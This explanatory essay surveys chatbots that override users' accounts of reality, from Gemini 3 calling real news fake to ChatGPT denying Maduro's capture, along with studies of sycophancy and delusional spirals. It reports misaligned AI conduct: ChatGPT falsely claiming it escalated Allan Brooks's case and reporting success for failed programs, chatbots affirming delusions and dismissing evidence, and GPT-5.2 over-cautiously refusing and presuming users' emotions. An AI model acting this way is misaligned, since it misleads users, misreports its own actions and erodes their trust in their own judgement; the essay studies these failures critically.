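Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its public launch in November 2025. He told it the date was November 17, 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it accused him of trying to trick it.

Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and Google search results, which are about the best evidence a user can offer in a chat window. According to BusinessGhana, the model called them AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the images. The images were genuine, so the details it described were not signs of forgery.

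Karpathy eventually noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. After he switched it on, the model found the current news, wrote that he had been right about everything, and apologised for "gaslighting you when you were the one telling the truth". It had earlier accused him of gaslighting it. Neither statement is evidence of what the model was trying to do, since it generated both in the same way.

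The story comes from Karpathy's own posts. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes him as writing that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025", and he did not answer a request for further comment. He found the argument amusing and never doubted the year. He also knew enough about these systems to find the missing setting, which many users would not have been able to do. The gap in the training data explains why the date was unfamiliar, but not why the model treated the evidence as forged. Researchers have since run tests on that question.

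### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, journalists at WIRED magazine asked the free versions of four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Their article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, gives the replies.

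ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It listed things the United States had supposedly not done, said Maduro was still in power, and blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise of the question. Gemini 3 confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources.

Anthropic's Claude first replied that the invasion "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT had training data about the attack. ChatGPT denied it and explained the user's supposed mistake, while Claude gave its cutoff date, so the reader could tell that its denial was unreliable for that day's news.

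A chatbot should not accept every assumption in a question. If the invasion had been a rumour, ChatGPT's reply would have been quite good. But it was wrong to be certain about something it could have checked and didn't.

WIRED called the denial "expected behavior" because of the model's training cutoff. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the automatic process that decides when to search. The services do not search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had classed the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model.

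Other accounts differ on how long the problem lasted. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, found it gone a couple of hours later and supposed that OpenAI had patched it. But Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) describes denials through most of the day and cites forum users who said ChatGPT had called their screenshots fake. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT searched for some people's questions and not for others'. In that case, one person's test would not reliably show what other people saw, even on the same day.

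The Tow Center worried that such replies could persuade users that someone had manipulated them. WIRED thought it unlikely that many people would believe ChatGPT over the entire news media. Neither reported a user who changed their mind.

ChatGPT was still denying Maduro's capture more than three months later. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, from In That Howling Infinite, reprints a blogger's conversation from April 2026 in which Maduro came up in passing. After the first denials, the blogger listed CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR, the Library of Congress and several other sources. ChatGPT replied that an event of this size would have left a huge trail, that it could see none, and that the blogger's sources might be spoofed pages, vandalised Wikipedia articles or errors in an AI-written summary.

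This argument would be good if ChatGPT had searched, but nothing in the conversation suggests that it had. Without a search, it would find no trail of any event after its cutoff, real or invented. In May, when the blogger returned to a similar dispute about the mayor of New York, ChatGPT conceded that it had been too certain, then partly took the concession back in its next reply.

That dispute came from an essay by Abe Gurko, which the blog also reprints. In April 2026, ChatGPT told Gurko that Eric Adams was the mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on January 1. ChatGPT argued, then gave in grudgingly. When Gurko showed it his finished essay about the argument, it again denied that Mamdani was mayor and warned him not to publish. Gurko wrote that ChatGPT was implying he was "the crazy one", but he never doubted who the mayor was. He lost some trust in ChatGPT instead,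 and now checks its answers with Claude.

### A meeting with a teacher

Being able to look up public facts probably helped these users hold their ground, but a private conversation is harder to check. In *I'm an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?*, a column for the London newspaper City AM, Liu describes drafting an email to follow up on a conversation he and his wife had with their son's teacher. He asked ChatGPT only to correct the grammar and tighten the language.

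ChatGPT rewrote the email completely, on the grounds that the draft was "highlighting the wrong details". This made Liu nervous, and he put off sending the email. A few days later he showed the new version to his wife, who said it didn't reflect their conversation with the teacher at all. Then she read the chat log and began to question her own memory. After two more days of discussion, the couple were wondering "whether we'd had this specific conversation at all". Liu went back to his original draft, fixed a few errors and sent it.

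Liu has a doctorate in physics, founded an AI company and writes about the dangers of AI every week, but his expertise did not prevent the doubt. He thinks he and his wife assumed that ChatGPT drew on the "wisdom of the masses" and that they must be wrong if it disagreed with them.

Among the people a chatbot contradicted in these cases, only Liu and his wife report a gaslighting-like effect. In the words Liu quotes, ChatGPT criticises the email's emphasis, which is closer to reinterpretation, but does not deny that the meeting took place. The couple themselves went from "these are the wrong details" to "perhaps we never discussed them".

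Liu also suggests that ChatGPT fell back on a generic email because the meeting had covered an unusual mixture of topics, from his son's maths to *War and Peace*, and nothing similar appeared in its training text. That is plausible, but he did not test it.

The column quotes only fragments of the chat log, and its account of the couple's doubts relies on Liu's memory. He mentions no recording or notes of the meeting. People who go over a conversation for days may become less sure of it even without a chatbot. The order of events is some evidence of ChatGPT's influence, though, because his wife was confident that the rewritten email was wrong until she read ChatGPT's reasons for it. Nothing in the column suggests that either of them went on to distrust their memory of other matters.

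### Micky Small's soulmate

Liu's doubts began when ChatGPT criticised what he had written, whereas Micky Small's began when it told her about past lives she had never heard of. Small, a screenwriter in southern California, had used ChatGPT for her scripts for more than a year before this started in spring 2025. The chatbot called itself Solara and said that she would soon meet a soulmate she had known in 87 past lives. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* and CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* both draw on her chat logs.

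Small already believed in past lives, but at first she thought these claims were crazy. She says she repeatedly asked whether they were real. When she asked about the soulmate, supposedly named Aven, the chatbot replied, "She is not theoretical. She is not imaginary. She is here." It added that Aven got up in the morning and brushed her teeth like anyone else.

The chatbot then set the meeting for just before sunset on April 27, at a bench on the bluffs at Carpinteria, near Santa Barbara. Small went to look beforehand and found no bench. The chatbot said it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile up the road. On the evening of the meeting, she asked again whether it was sure. It answered, "I am absolutely sure," but nobody came.

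When Small asked what had happened, ChatGPT switched to its ordinary voice. It apologised and told her that if it had led her to expect something in real life, that was not true. This was the honest answer to the question she had been asking for weeks. But the chatbot soon returned to Solara's voice and said the soulmate had not been ready.

Small kept hoping for another month. The chatbot set a second meeting, at a Los Angeles bookstore on May 24 at 3:14 p.m., and again nobody came. When she confronted it, it replied, "I led you there twice." This time she stopped believing the story and went back through her conversations to find out how it had started. She later dealt with the experience in therapy, and she now helps moderate an online support group.

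A replacement story can evidently survive a failed prediction if the chatbot keeps adding to it. The chatbot explained the missing bench as a small mistake about the location, and the woman's absence by saying she was not ready. Each addition made the story fit what Small had just seen, so her observations did less to refute it than they should have.

The logs support much of this account, including the appointment at Carpinteria, the assurances about Aven and the final confrontation. Other parts, such as the brief retraction after the beach, depend on Small's memory. The beginning is the least certain. She told NPR that the chatbot raised past lives unprompted during ordinary writing work, and that she never asked for role play. She told CBS News that the story began when she asked how long they had been working together, and the chatbot hinted that it had been much longer than a year and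 a half. The two versions may describe parts of the same exchange, but it is unclear how much her questions prompted the story.

Small might have gone on believing in past lives even if she had never used a chatbot, but her idea that a particular woman would be waiting on a particular beach that evening is much harder to explain without one.

### Allan Brooks and the reality checks

The fullest record in this section comes from Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. In May 2025, after watching a video with his son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He spent 300 hours talking to it over the next three weeks, writing about 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply. He later gave the full chat history to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

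ChatGPT praised Brooks's remarks about mathematics and helped him turn them into a theory in which numbers could "emerge" over time. It told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. It first wrote real programs to demonstrate this, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the ideas for the newspaper, found neither the formulas nor the programs convincing. At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies. Almost nobody answered, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious.

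Brooks had not finished high school, and he doubted the story from the start. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". Near the end he asked whether the whole thing could have been a hallucination, and it replied, "The work is sound." He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all.

He could not check the mathematics himself, so he kept asking ChatGPT, the source of the claim, whether it was true. Fifty assurances from the same conversation are little better evidence than one, just as repeating a denial adds little to the first. He then described the theory to Gemini, which he used at work, and it rated the chance of the theory being true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long argument it said that the story was false.

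Fortune (2025) uses the word "gaslighting" in its report on Brooks, but the word fits only part of what happened. ChatGPT mostly raised his confidence in himself as a mathematician. It also talked him out of his doubts, which were the soundest part of his judgement, and he ended up trusting his theory far too much.

Sycophancy alone does not fully explain this, since ChatGPT could have agreed with Brooks's doubts instead. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene so far. By the time Brooks asked, the conversation was already about a great discovery.

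An experiment by The New York Times supports her comparison. Reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation, each under 20 messages long, and had each model write the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had rejected it when Brooks described it from scratch. The test was small and covered only one man's conversation, but it suggests that the earlier messages mattered more than which model was answering, and that starting a new conversation can help when the error lies in the old one. Toner noted that a new ChatGPT conversation may still draw on earlier ones through its memory feature.

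ChatGPT then told Brooks a second false story, which Adler (2025) recounts from the full transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. When Brooks said that someone must report the episode to OpenAI at once, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks, by now suspicious, asked whether this was true. ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically raised a critical flag and that it had raised another manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said that the case was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

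ChatGPT could do none of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that the chatbot cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. *Man spends 300 hours with ChatGPT, ends up with mental health issues* (Pakistan Today, 2025) reports that Adler himself briefly believed the claim. A user who had never worked at OpenAI had even less information for judging it. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A later reply acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

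Brooks doubted himself most after he learned the truth. He told ChatGPT that he was "just a fool with dreams and a phone". He feared that he had an undiagnosed mental illness and began seeing a therapist. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts and felt deeply ashamed.

Clinicians disagreed about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a significant role. His therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. How much of his fear was warranted depends partly on who is right. The transcript also cannot show how he would have fared that month without ChatGPT.

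His story also led other people to come forward. A user called James, who was trying to rescue what he believed was a trapped chatbot, read about Brooks and recognised himself. So did Chad Nicholls of Ohio, who had spent six months developing a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT's help. Nicholls told CBS News that he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the project was real and it always said yes. Cases found this way tend to resemble the first one, and they exclude anyone who still believes such a story.

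### The fiancé's screenshots

A chatbot can also override the account of someone who is not using it. For *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, Dupré interviewed a woman whose fiancé turned to ChatGPT for "therapy" in mid-2024, when the couple were having difficulties. He spent hours each day typing in what she said and did, and sent her screenshots of the replies, which diagnosed her with personality disorders and insisted that she was hiding her real feelings behind coded language.

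ChatGPT's replies about the woman were based only on her fiancé's description of her, not on what she knew she felt. He still treated them as evidence, asking, "Why would it say this about you, if this is not true?" She said that whatever she tried, ChatGPT would "twist it". If ChatGPT described her words as a code, even a plain denial could be taken as part of that code.

The woman said that her fiancé became paranoid and violent, repeatedly pushing her to the ground and once punching her. After he moved out, he posted accusations, her children's names and intimate images of her online. She could not leave her house for months. She called the content of the screenshots "just awful, awful things". The documented harm came from her fiancé's beliefs and actions, and Dupré does not report that she came to believe what the screenshots said or to doubt her own mind.

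He appears to have been sincere, so on McDonald's account he was not gaslighting her, though on Podosky's he may have been.

The evidence is the woman's testimony and the man's posts, which Dupré reviewed. To protect the woman, Dupré quotes neither the posts nor his ChatGPT transcripts, so readers cannot tell whether he asked ChatGPT for a diagnosis or it gave one unprompted, or how he had described the woman beforehand. As far as the woman knew, he had no history of delusions or abuse, but that does not show that ChatGPT caused either.

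Dupré identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed someone's fixation on a real person. In one, a woman believed she had a divine connection with a couple she barely knew, and asked ChatGPT why they were not responding to her messages. It told her they were avoiding her because she was "undeniably right".

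## Large collections of user posts and conversations

Researchers have also studied much larger collections than the published transcripts: Reddit posts, ordinary Claude conversations, the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them, and the notes ChatGPT keeps on its users. They came across some denials, reinterpretations and replacement stories while looking for something else, usually sycophancy, and their figures depend heavily on what they were looking for.

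### Complaints on Reddit

Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for posts from July to December 2025. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from some 54,000 users, and sorted the complaints into five groups. Three are delusion, addiction and the use of ChatGPT as an unsupervised therapist. The other two come closer to describing a chatbot that overrides a person's account of their own experience.

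In "digressing narratives", ChatGPT steers users away from their own understanding. One user tends to apologise too much, so they asked for help with an email dismissing a colleague. ChatGPT portrayed the colleague as a villain and ended the email with a motivational speech. Another user asked for research on both sides of a disputed topic, and ChatGPT said that nothing supported the conservative side. When the user found many peer-reviewed papers that did, ChatGPT rejected them as outdated, although the papers it had recommended were older.

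The category is loose and includes people whom ChatGPT encouraged to think it had feelings for them. Noshin and Sultana note that reframing can also help, for instance by challenging a harmful belief. The dismissal email comes closest to a reinterpretation, since ChatGPT accepted what was happening but gave it a different meaning.

The other group, "implicating users for models' limitations", covers replies that blame the user for the chatbot's own failure. One user complained that ChatGPT invents information with complete confidence and, when challenged, apologises that the user misunderstood. Another wrote that when they kept trying to correct a wrong answer, ChatGPT twisted their words and repeatedly sent them links to a mental health crisis line. They said it admitted the mistake only after they had shown screenshots to Gemini to confirm that the answer was wrong.

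Noshin and Sultana take the crisis-line links, which the user received after correcting the chatbot, as a suggestion that the user had mental health problems. If they are right, this was a much stronger challenge than "you misunderstood", because it cast doubt on the user's judgement in general. But a system trained to look for signs of distress could have reacted to angry wording rather than the facts in dispute. The user had no way to tell which had happened.

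The paper also states that such replies caused users to doubt themselves, but neither of the two users it cites on this point reports self-doubt. One describes ChatGPT's habit as troubling, and the other went to a second chatbot for support and won the argument. They seem to have lost trust in ChatGPT, much as Abe Gurko did after his dispute about the mayor of New York. Noshin and Sultana paraphrased every post to protect its author, so the exact wording can't settle the matter.

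The user who complained about being told they had misunderstood also reported that ChatGPT had told them during a conflict with a colleague that their feelings were completely justified, and had praised their courage, when they were reading too much into things. In ordinary use, this one person encountered the same mixture of giving in to users and resisting them that researchers find in tests.

The search method makes it hard to tell how often any of this happens. Noshin and Sultana extracted 1,480 usable keywords from published research and had a program compare each one with the word "sycophancy". Such programs represent each word as a list of numbers, treat that list as a direction in space, and score two words by the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. They kept the 73 keywords that scored at least 0.3, ran the search, and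 set aside posts unrelated to sycophancy. A post saying "it told me the election never happened" might not contain any of these keywords, so the search could have missed it.

The paper's counts of the themes are also rough, because they come from matching posts against word lists. About 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusion and 1.4% addiction. The paper gives no figure for digressing narratives or for blaming the user, so it shows that people make these complaints but not how often.

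The forum's users most often recommended wording the instructions to ChatGPT more carefully. They also suggested starting a new conversation or asking another model the same question. Noshin and Sultana recommend changing the product so that when a user disputes a fact, the chatbot searches before answering, then either admits the error or shows its sources. This would have ended the argument about Maduro's capture at the first objection, but it would not help Liu and his wife, whose conversation with the teacher was not on the web.

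### A million and a half Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) drew about 1.5 million conversations at random from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Unlike a study that starts from complaints, it could include users who didn't complain. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. A small model first screened out conversations with no bearing on the study, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from its ratings and from summaries of similar conversations.

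Among other things, it rated each conversation's "reality distortion potential", meaning its potential to leave the user with false beliefs about the world. The ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe. Severe cases include those in which Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) was rated severe. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues regard this second figure as a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief don't necessarily come back and mention it.

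The rates vary widely by subject. For this comparison, the researchers combined distorted beliefs with two other problems, users handing Claude their moral judgements and their personal decisions, and counted both moderate and severe cases. On this broader measure, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle qualified, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore low partly because so many people use Claude to write code. Relationships and health are also subjects on which Claude often has no information except what the user tells it.

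Claude most often distorted a belief by agreeing with it, and next most often by giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. It rarely did so by contradicting users or by outright invention. The most frequent subject was what other people were thinking. In one large group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them, and asked Claude whether they were crazy. Claude endorsed their suspicions with words such as "CONFIRMED". These users are far more like Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT talked out of his doubts, than like the person whom Bing accused of having the wrong year.

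The paper includes the full rating instructions, which explain some of this pattern. Objections from the user lower the score. If the user keeps objecting, the rater should normally treat the exchange as a healthy one in which the user is working out what is true. One mark of a severe case is that the user rarely objects. Wrong calculations and faulty code don't count at all. If the argument about *Avatar* had been in the sample, Bing's false claims would have raised its score and each of the user's objections would have lowered it. The measure is reasonable for finding people who have come to believe something false, but it will tend to miss cases where the chatbot denies something and the user resists.

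Two of the instructions let the rater count more cases. A user who asks "are you sure?" and then accepts one confident claim after another doesn't count as having pushed back, so a story like Micky Small's could still receive a high score. The rater should also treat a confident statement about the user's state of mind, such as "You're mentally fried", as a factual claim that may be false, so reinterpretations of a user's experience can count too. The paper reports that distortions of how users saw themselves were fairly common, but these include flattery, such as Claude telling some users that they were prophets.

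The severe rate is reported to three decimal places but is less precise than that. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, so some "severe" cases are probably moderate and some moderate ones severe. The first screening also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full rating would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one of the three main problems. False alarms matter more because severe cases are rare, corresponding to about 1,140 of the 110,000 conversations that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,000 as severe, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error of that size. Sharma and colleagues offer the numbers as a broad picture.

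They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. A developer who relied on such ratings would get no warning of the problem and might make it worse. Anthropic's own preference model is a program trained to predict which replies people will prefer. But using it to choose replies to 360 prompts written to invite this kind of harm barely changed how often the replies were harmful. These findings mostly concern falsehoods that users welcomed, so they don't show how users rate a chatbot that tells them they are wrong about their own lives.

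The study's clearest evidence about self-trust comes from about 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it immediately. The summary of these cases includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users had trusted Claude's judgement over their own on a matter they knew better. Their loss of self-trust was apparently brief, since their regret shows that they still valued their own intuition. They had asked Claude for the words, and nothing in the summary suggests that it told them to ignore their intuition.

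### Nineteen users and their chat logs

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over weeks or months. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected long records from a few people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a person's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. The paper reports 19 users, with 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages in total, although a Stanford University news item, *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, describes it as a study of 19 conversations.

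All 19 participants were in the study because they or their families reported psychological harm. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Some participants had already appeared in press reports, and the researchers thank Allan Brooks for helping to find others, so the study partly overlaps with the published cases. Its percentages describe what happens inside such spirals and can't be used to estimate how many users fall into one. Two of the 19 participants supplied almost half of the messages.

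The researchers defined 28 labels for things that users and chatbots do, and used a Google model to apply them to every message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. The label closest to denial is "dismisses counterevidence", which covers messages that explain away good evidence against the story so far. In the paper's example, a user's program had failed to find a factor of a number, and the chatbot replied that the idea wasn't wrong and that they were still only in the first phase of verification.

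Stanford University quotes Jared Moore, the paper's first author, as saying that chatbots are often "dismissing counterevidence". The logs contain examples, but the study can't reliably count them. The researchers tested each label by having people read 20 messages. For the label covering dismissed counterevidence, most readers found no example in any of the 20, and at the final threshold the Google model flagged none either. That counts as perfect agreement, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise a dismissal. The readers disagreed among themselves on four of the messages, and overall they agreed no better than chance would predict. Moore and colleagues also report weak agreement on a related label, for chatbots that claim abilities they don't have, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks that it had reported his case.

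The individual histories are more useful here than the counts. One participant had been discussing whether AI was sentient, and brought the chatbot articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence that it wasn't. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others "have worked very hard to suppress". This replacement story is hard to challenge, since anyone who disputes it could be one of the people suppressing the truth. The participant was right to seek outside evidence, but then relied on the chatbot to judge it.

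Another user, after receiving contradictory answers about what the chatbot could access, wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." This message expresses doubt about the chatbot, but the logs rarely show whether a user also came to distrust their own memory or reasoning. The researchers had no psychological measurements from before or after the conversations.

Where the logs identify the model, 81% of messages came from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, so they may not show how newer models behave. A follow-up, *DelusionEval* (2026), took 677 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had been through such spirals and had current chatbots write the next reply. The newer models still produced the same kinds of behaviour. This is a demanding test, however, because the earlier replies in each conversation already support the delusion.

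### "Take a breath"

The evidence so far is mostly about chatbots that agree too much, but the best-documented case of habitual reinterpretation comes from a model that seems to have had a different fault. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, with GPT-5.3 Instant. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the older model could be overbearing and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It promised fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." and said that the update reflected user feedback. Hall, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*, reports that the older model's formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

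Telling someone to take a breath implies that they are agitated. If they are calm, the chatbot has accepted their question but misdescribed how they feel. They can object, but an agitated person might also say "I'm perfectly calm", so the objection does little to show that they are.

In an example from OpenAI, someone asked, "why can't i find love in san francisco", and GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring them that they were not broken. It later added that none of the likely reasons meant they were unlovable. The question doesn't mention being broken or unlovable. The person may have felt that way, but they might equally have been annoyed, or curious about the city, and GPT-5.2 Instant treated them as someone who needed comfort before finding out how they felt.

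This is a mild form of reinterpretation. It is a weak challenge by Kirk-Giannini's test, because sensible people do sometimes misjudge their own mood. The jokes suggest that many users found the habit irritating or funny, which is very different from doubting themselves. OpenAI did not publish a count of the complaints or of the replies that prompted them, but it did confirm that one of its very widely used models tended to do this, which screenshots alone could not establish.

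OpenAI did not say what caused the tone, but it had been under considerable pressure over users' safety in the preceding months. Moore and colleagues list the main events. In August 2025, after press coverage of teenage suicides, OpenAI described changes that would make ChatGPT more empathic, point people in distress to crisis lines, and send some conversations to human reviewers. In November, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions, dependency and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards. Such pressure gives a company a strong reason to train a model to notice distress and calm people down.

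GPT-5.2's soothing manner could plausibly have been a side effect of safety work, though neither OpenAI nor Moore and colleagues make the connection. The announcement offers a little support. In it, OpenAI also admits that GPT-5.2 Instant was too cautious on sensitive subjects, and shows the model beginning its answer to a question about long-distance archery by explaining why it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. But the tone could also come from fine-tuning. If the people who rate answers like warm and caring replies, a model can learn to comfort everybody, even without pressure from lawsuits.

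A model that checks for distress will often misjudge calm people, even if it is good at the task, because severe vulnerability is rare. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in about one Claude conversation in 300, or 100 in 30,000. If a model correctly offered comfort in 95 of those 100 conversations and wrongly offered it in only 2% of the other 29,900 (598 conversations), about 86% of the people it comforted would not be in severe difficulty. The accuracy figures are invented, but any rare condition gives a similar result unless false alarms are rarer still.

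A developer might accept that ratio because an unnecessary "take a breath" annoys someone, while a missed warning can lead to a death. In the Stanford logs, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases after a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Still, a chatbot can offer help without telling people what they feel. Unlike "Stop. Take a breath.", the offer "If this is weighing on you, I can suggest someone to talk to" doesn't override the user's own account. The same distinction applies to the Reddit user who received crisis-line links in the middle of a factual dispute.

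The newer model still describes its users. OpenAI presents GPT-5.3 Instant's reply to the San Francisco question as an improvement, and the reply drops the opening reassurance. But it also describes the user, "based on how you talk about relationships", as tending to want authenticity and depth, and mentions that they are moving to New York soon. The user's eight-word question contains none of this. The model may have drawn on earlier conversations or made some of it up, and OpenAI doesn't explain this on its page.

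### What ChatGPT's memory records

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about the user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained copies of their data under European data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of these users had saved notes.

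Only 4% of the notes followed a request such as "remember this". ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allows when information might be useful later. About half of all the notes (52%) recorded something psychological, most often a wish or a goal. One example in the paper is a note that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. A person might say something like that on a bad evening, but once saved it reads like a lasting trait, and the model may treat it as one months later.

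Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes are directly grounded in what users wrote, but their method provides weak evidence that the notes are accurate. They measured how many of the words in a note also appeared in the user's text. The 84% is the average across notes when each is compared with the user's whole history, and the figure is 47% when each is compared only with the message that triggered it. A note can also share most of its words with the user's text and still get the meaning wrong. For example, "The user wants to leave his wife" and "The user doesn't want to leave his wife" have almost all their words in common. The whole history also includes earlier notes written by ChatGPT, so a mistake in one note could make a later repetition of it look well grounded.

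In a second, more informative check, the researchers used GPT-4o to rate whether each note followed from what the user had written. Its ratings mostly matched their own on a sample of 50 notes. It rated 77% of the notes as direct statements or fair paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been choosing music for somebody else.

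The notes are therefore mostly faithful, but about 185 of the 2,050 are weak or unsupported, an average of nearly three for each person with notes on file. Some of those will be false alarms, because users had uploaded documents that GPT-4o couldn't see. The rest could lead ChatGPT to insist, based on a stored note, that a user once mentioned a brother when they hadn't. Dash and colleagues didn't check whether this happens, because they studied how the notes were created and not how ChatGPT later used them.

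A note also records only what a person typed, which may be false because users misremember, exaggerate, change their minds and write fiction. The paper includes a note that someone's occupation "has been changed to a creative director", which came from a request to give a person a more interesting job than travel writer and photographer. A reader who hadn't seen that request could mistake the note for a fact about somebody's career.

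Users can open the list of notes, correct it and delete entries, which gives them a better way to settle a dispute than most people in the published transcripts had. But some users probably don't know the list exists, since ChatGPT writes nearly all of it without being asked. The original conversation is better evidence than the notes, but if the user has deleted it, the only remaining record of what they said may be a note in ChatGPT's words.

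## Tests of why models hold to their own version

Chat logs rarely show why a chatbot wrote what it did, because each conversation happened only once. In a test, researchers can run the same exchange thousands of times and change one thing, such as the training examples or whether the model can see its earlier answer. Some of these tests help explain why a chatbot told Andrej Karpathy that the year was not 2025, even though it had been given real news articles.

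### Disbelief about the date

Users had complained of a similar problem with the previous generation of Gemini models before Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that there was "no way to convince it otherwise". Another had noticed that Gemini treated anything newer than its training data as a typing error.

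Gemini 3 Pro writes out some reasoning before it answers, which users can open and read. In early 2026 this reasoning often treated the present as hypothetical, even when the final answer was correct. When one user asked who led the US Department of War, the model searched the web and gave the right name, but its reasoning described the 2026 news reports as resembling satire or an alternate reality. Its reasoning on other questions included the possibility that the system clock was wrong, or that someone was testing the model with invented search results.

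More evidence may not change the conclusion of a model that reasons this way. Under Bayes' rule, a news article should raise the odds that it is really 2026 only if the article is more likely to appear in the real 2026 than in a staged test. If a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the date is real and treats realistic articles as equally likely in both cases, the odds are still 1 to 99 after ten articles. These numbers are invented, and a language model may not calculate anything like them, but Gemini's replies to Karpathy fit the pattern because it treated each new article as another fake.

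Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the source of this habit in Gemini's training. They first asked which stage mattered. Gemini learns to predict text, then learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared two Gemini models trained without reinforcement learning with their released versions. The released versions scored very similarly to the others on tests of unsafe replies, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks.

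Most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour appears to be in place before reinforcement learning begins. The team does not extend this finding to other companies' models. One reader objected that it might only show that Google's reinforcement learning for safety is weak.

### Swapping the training answers

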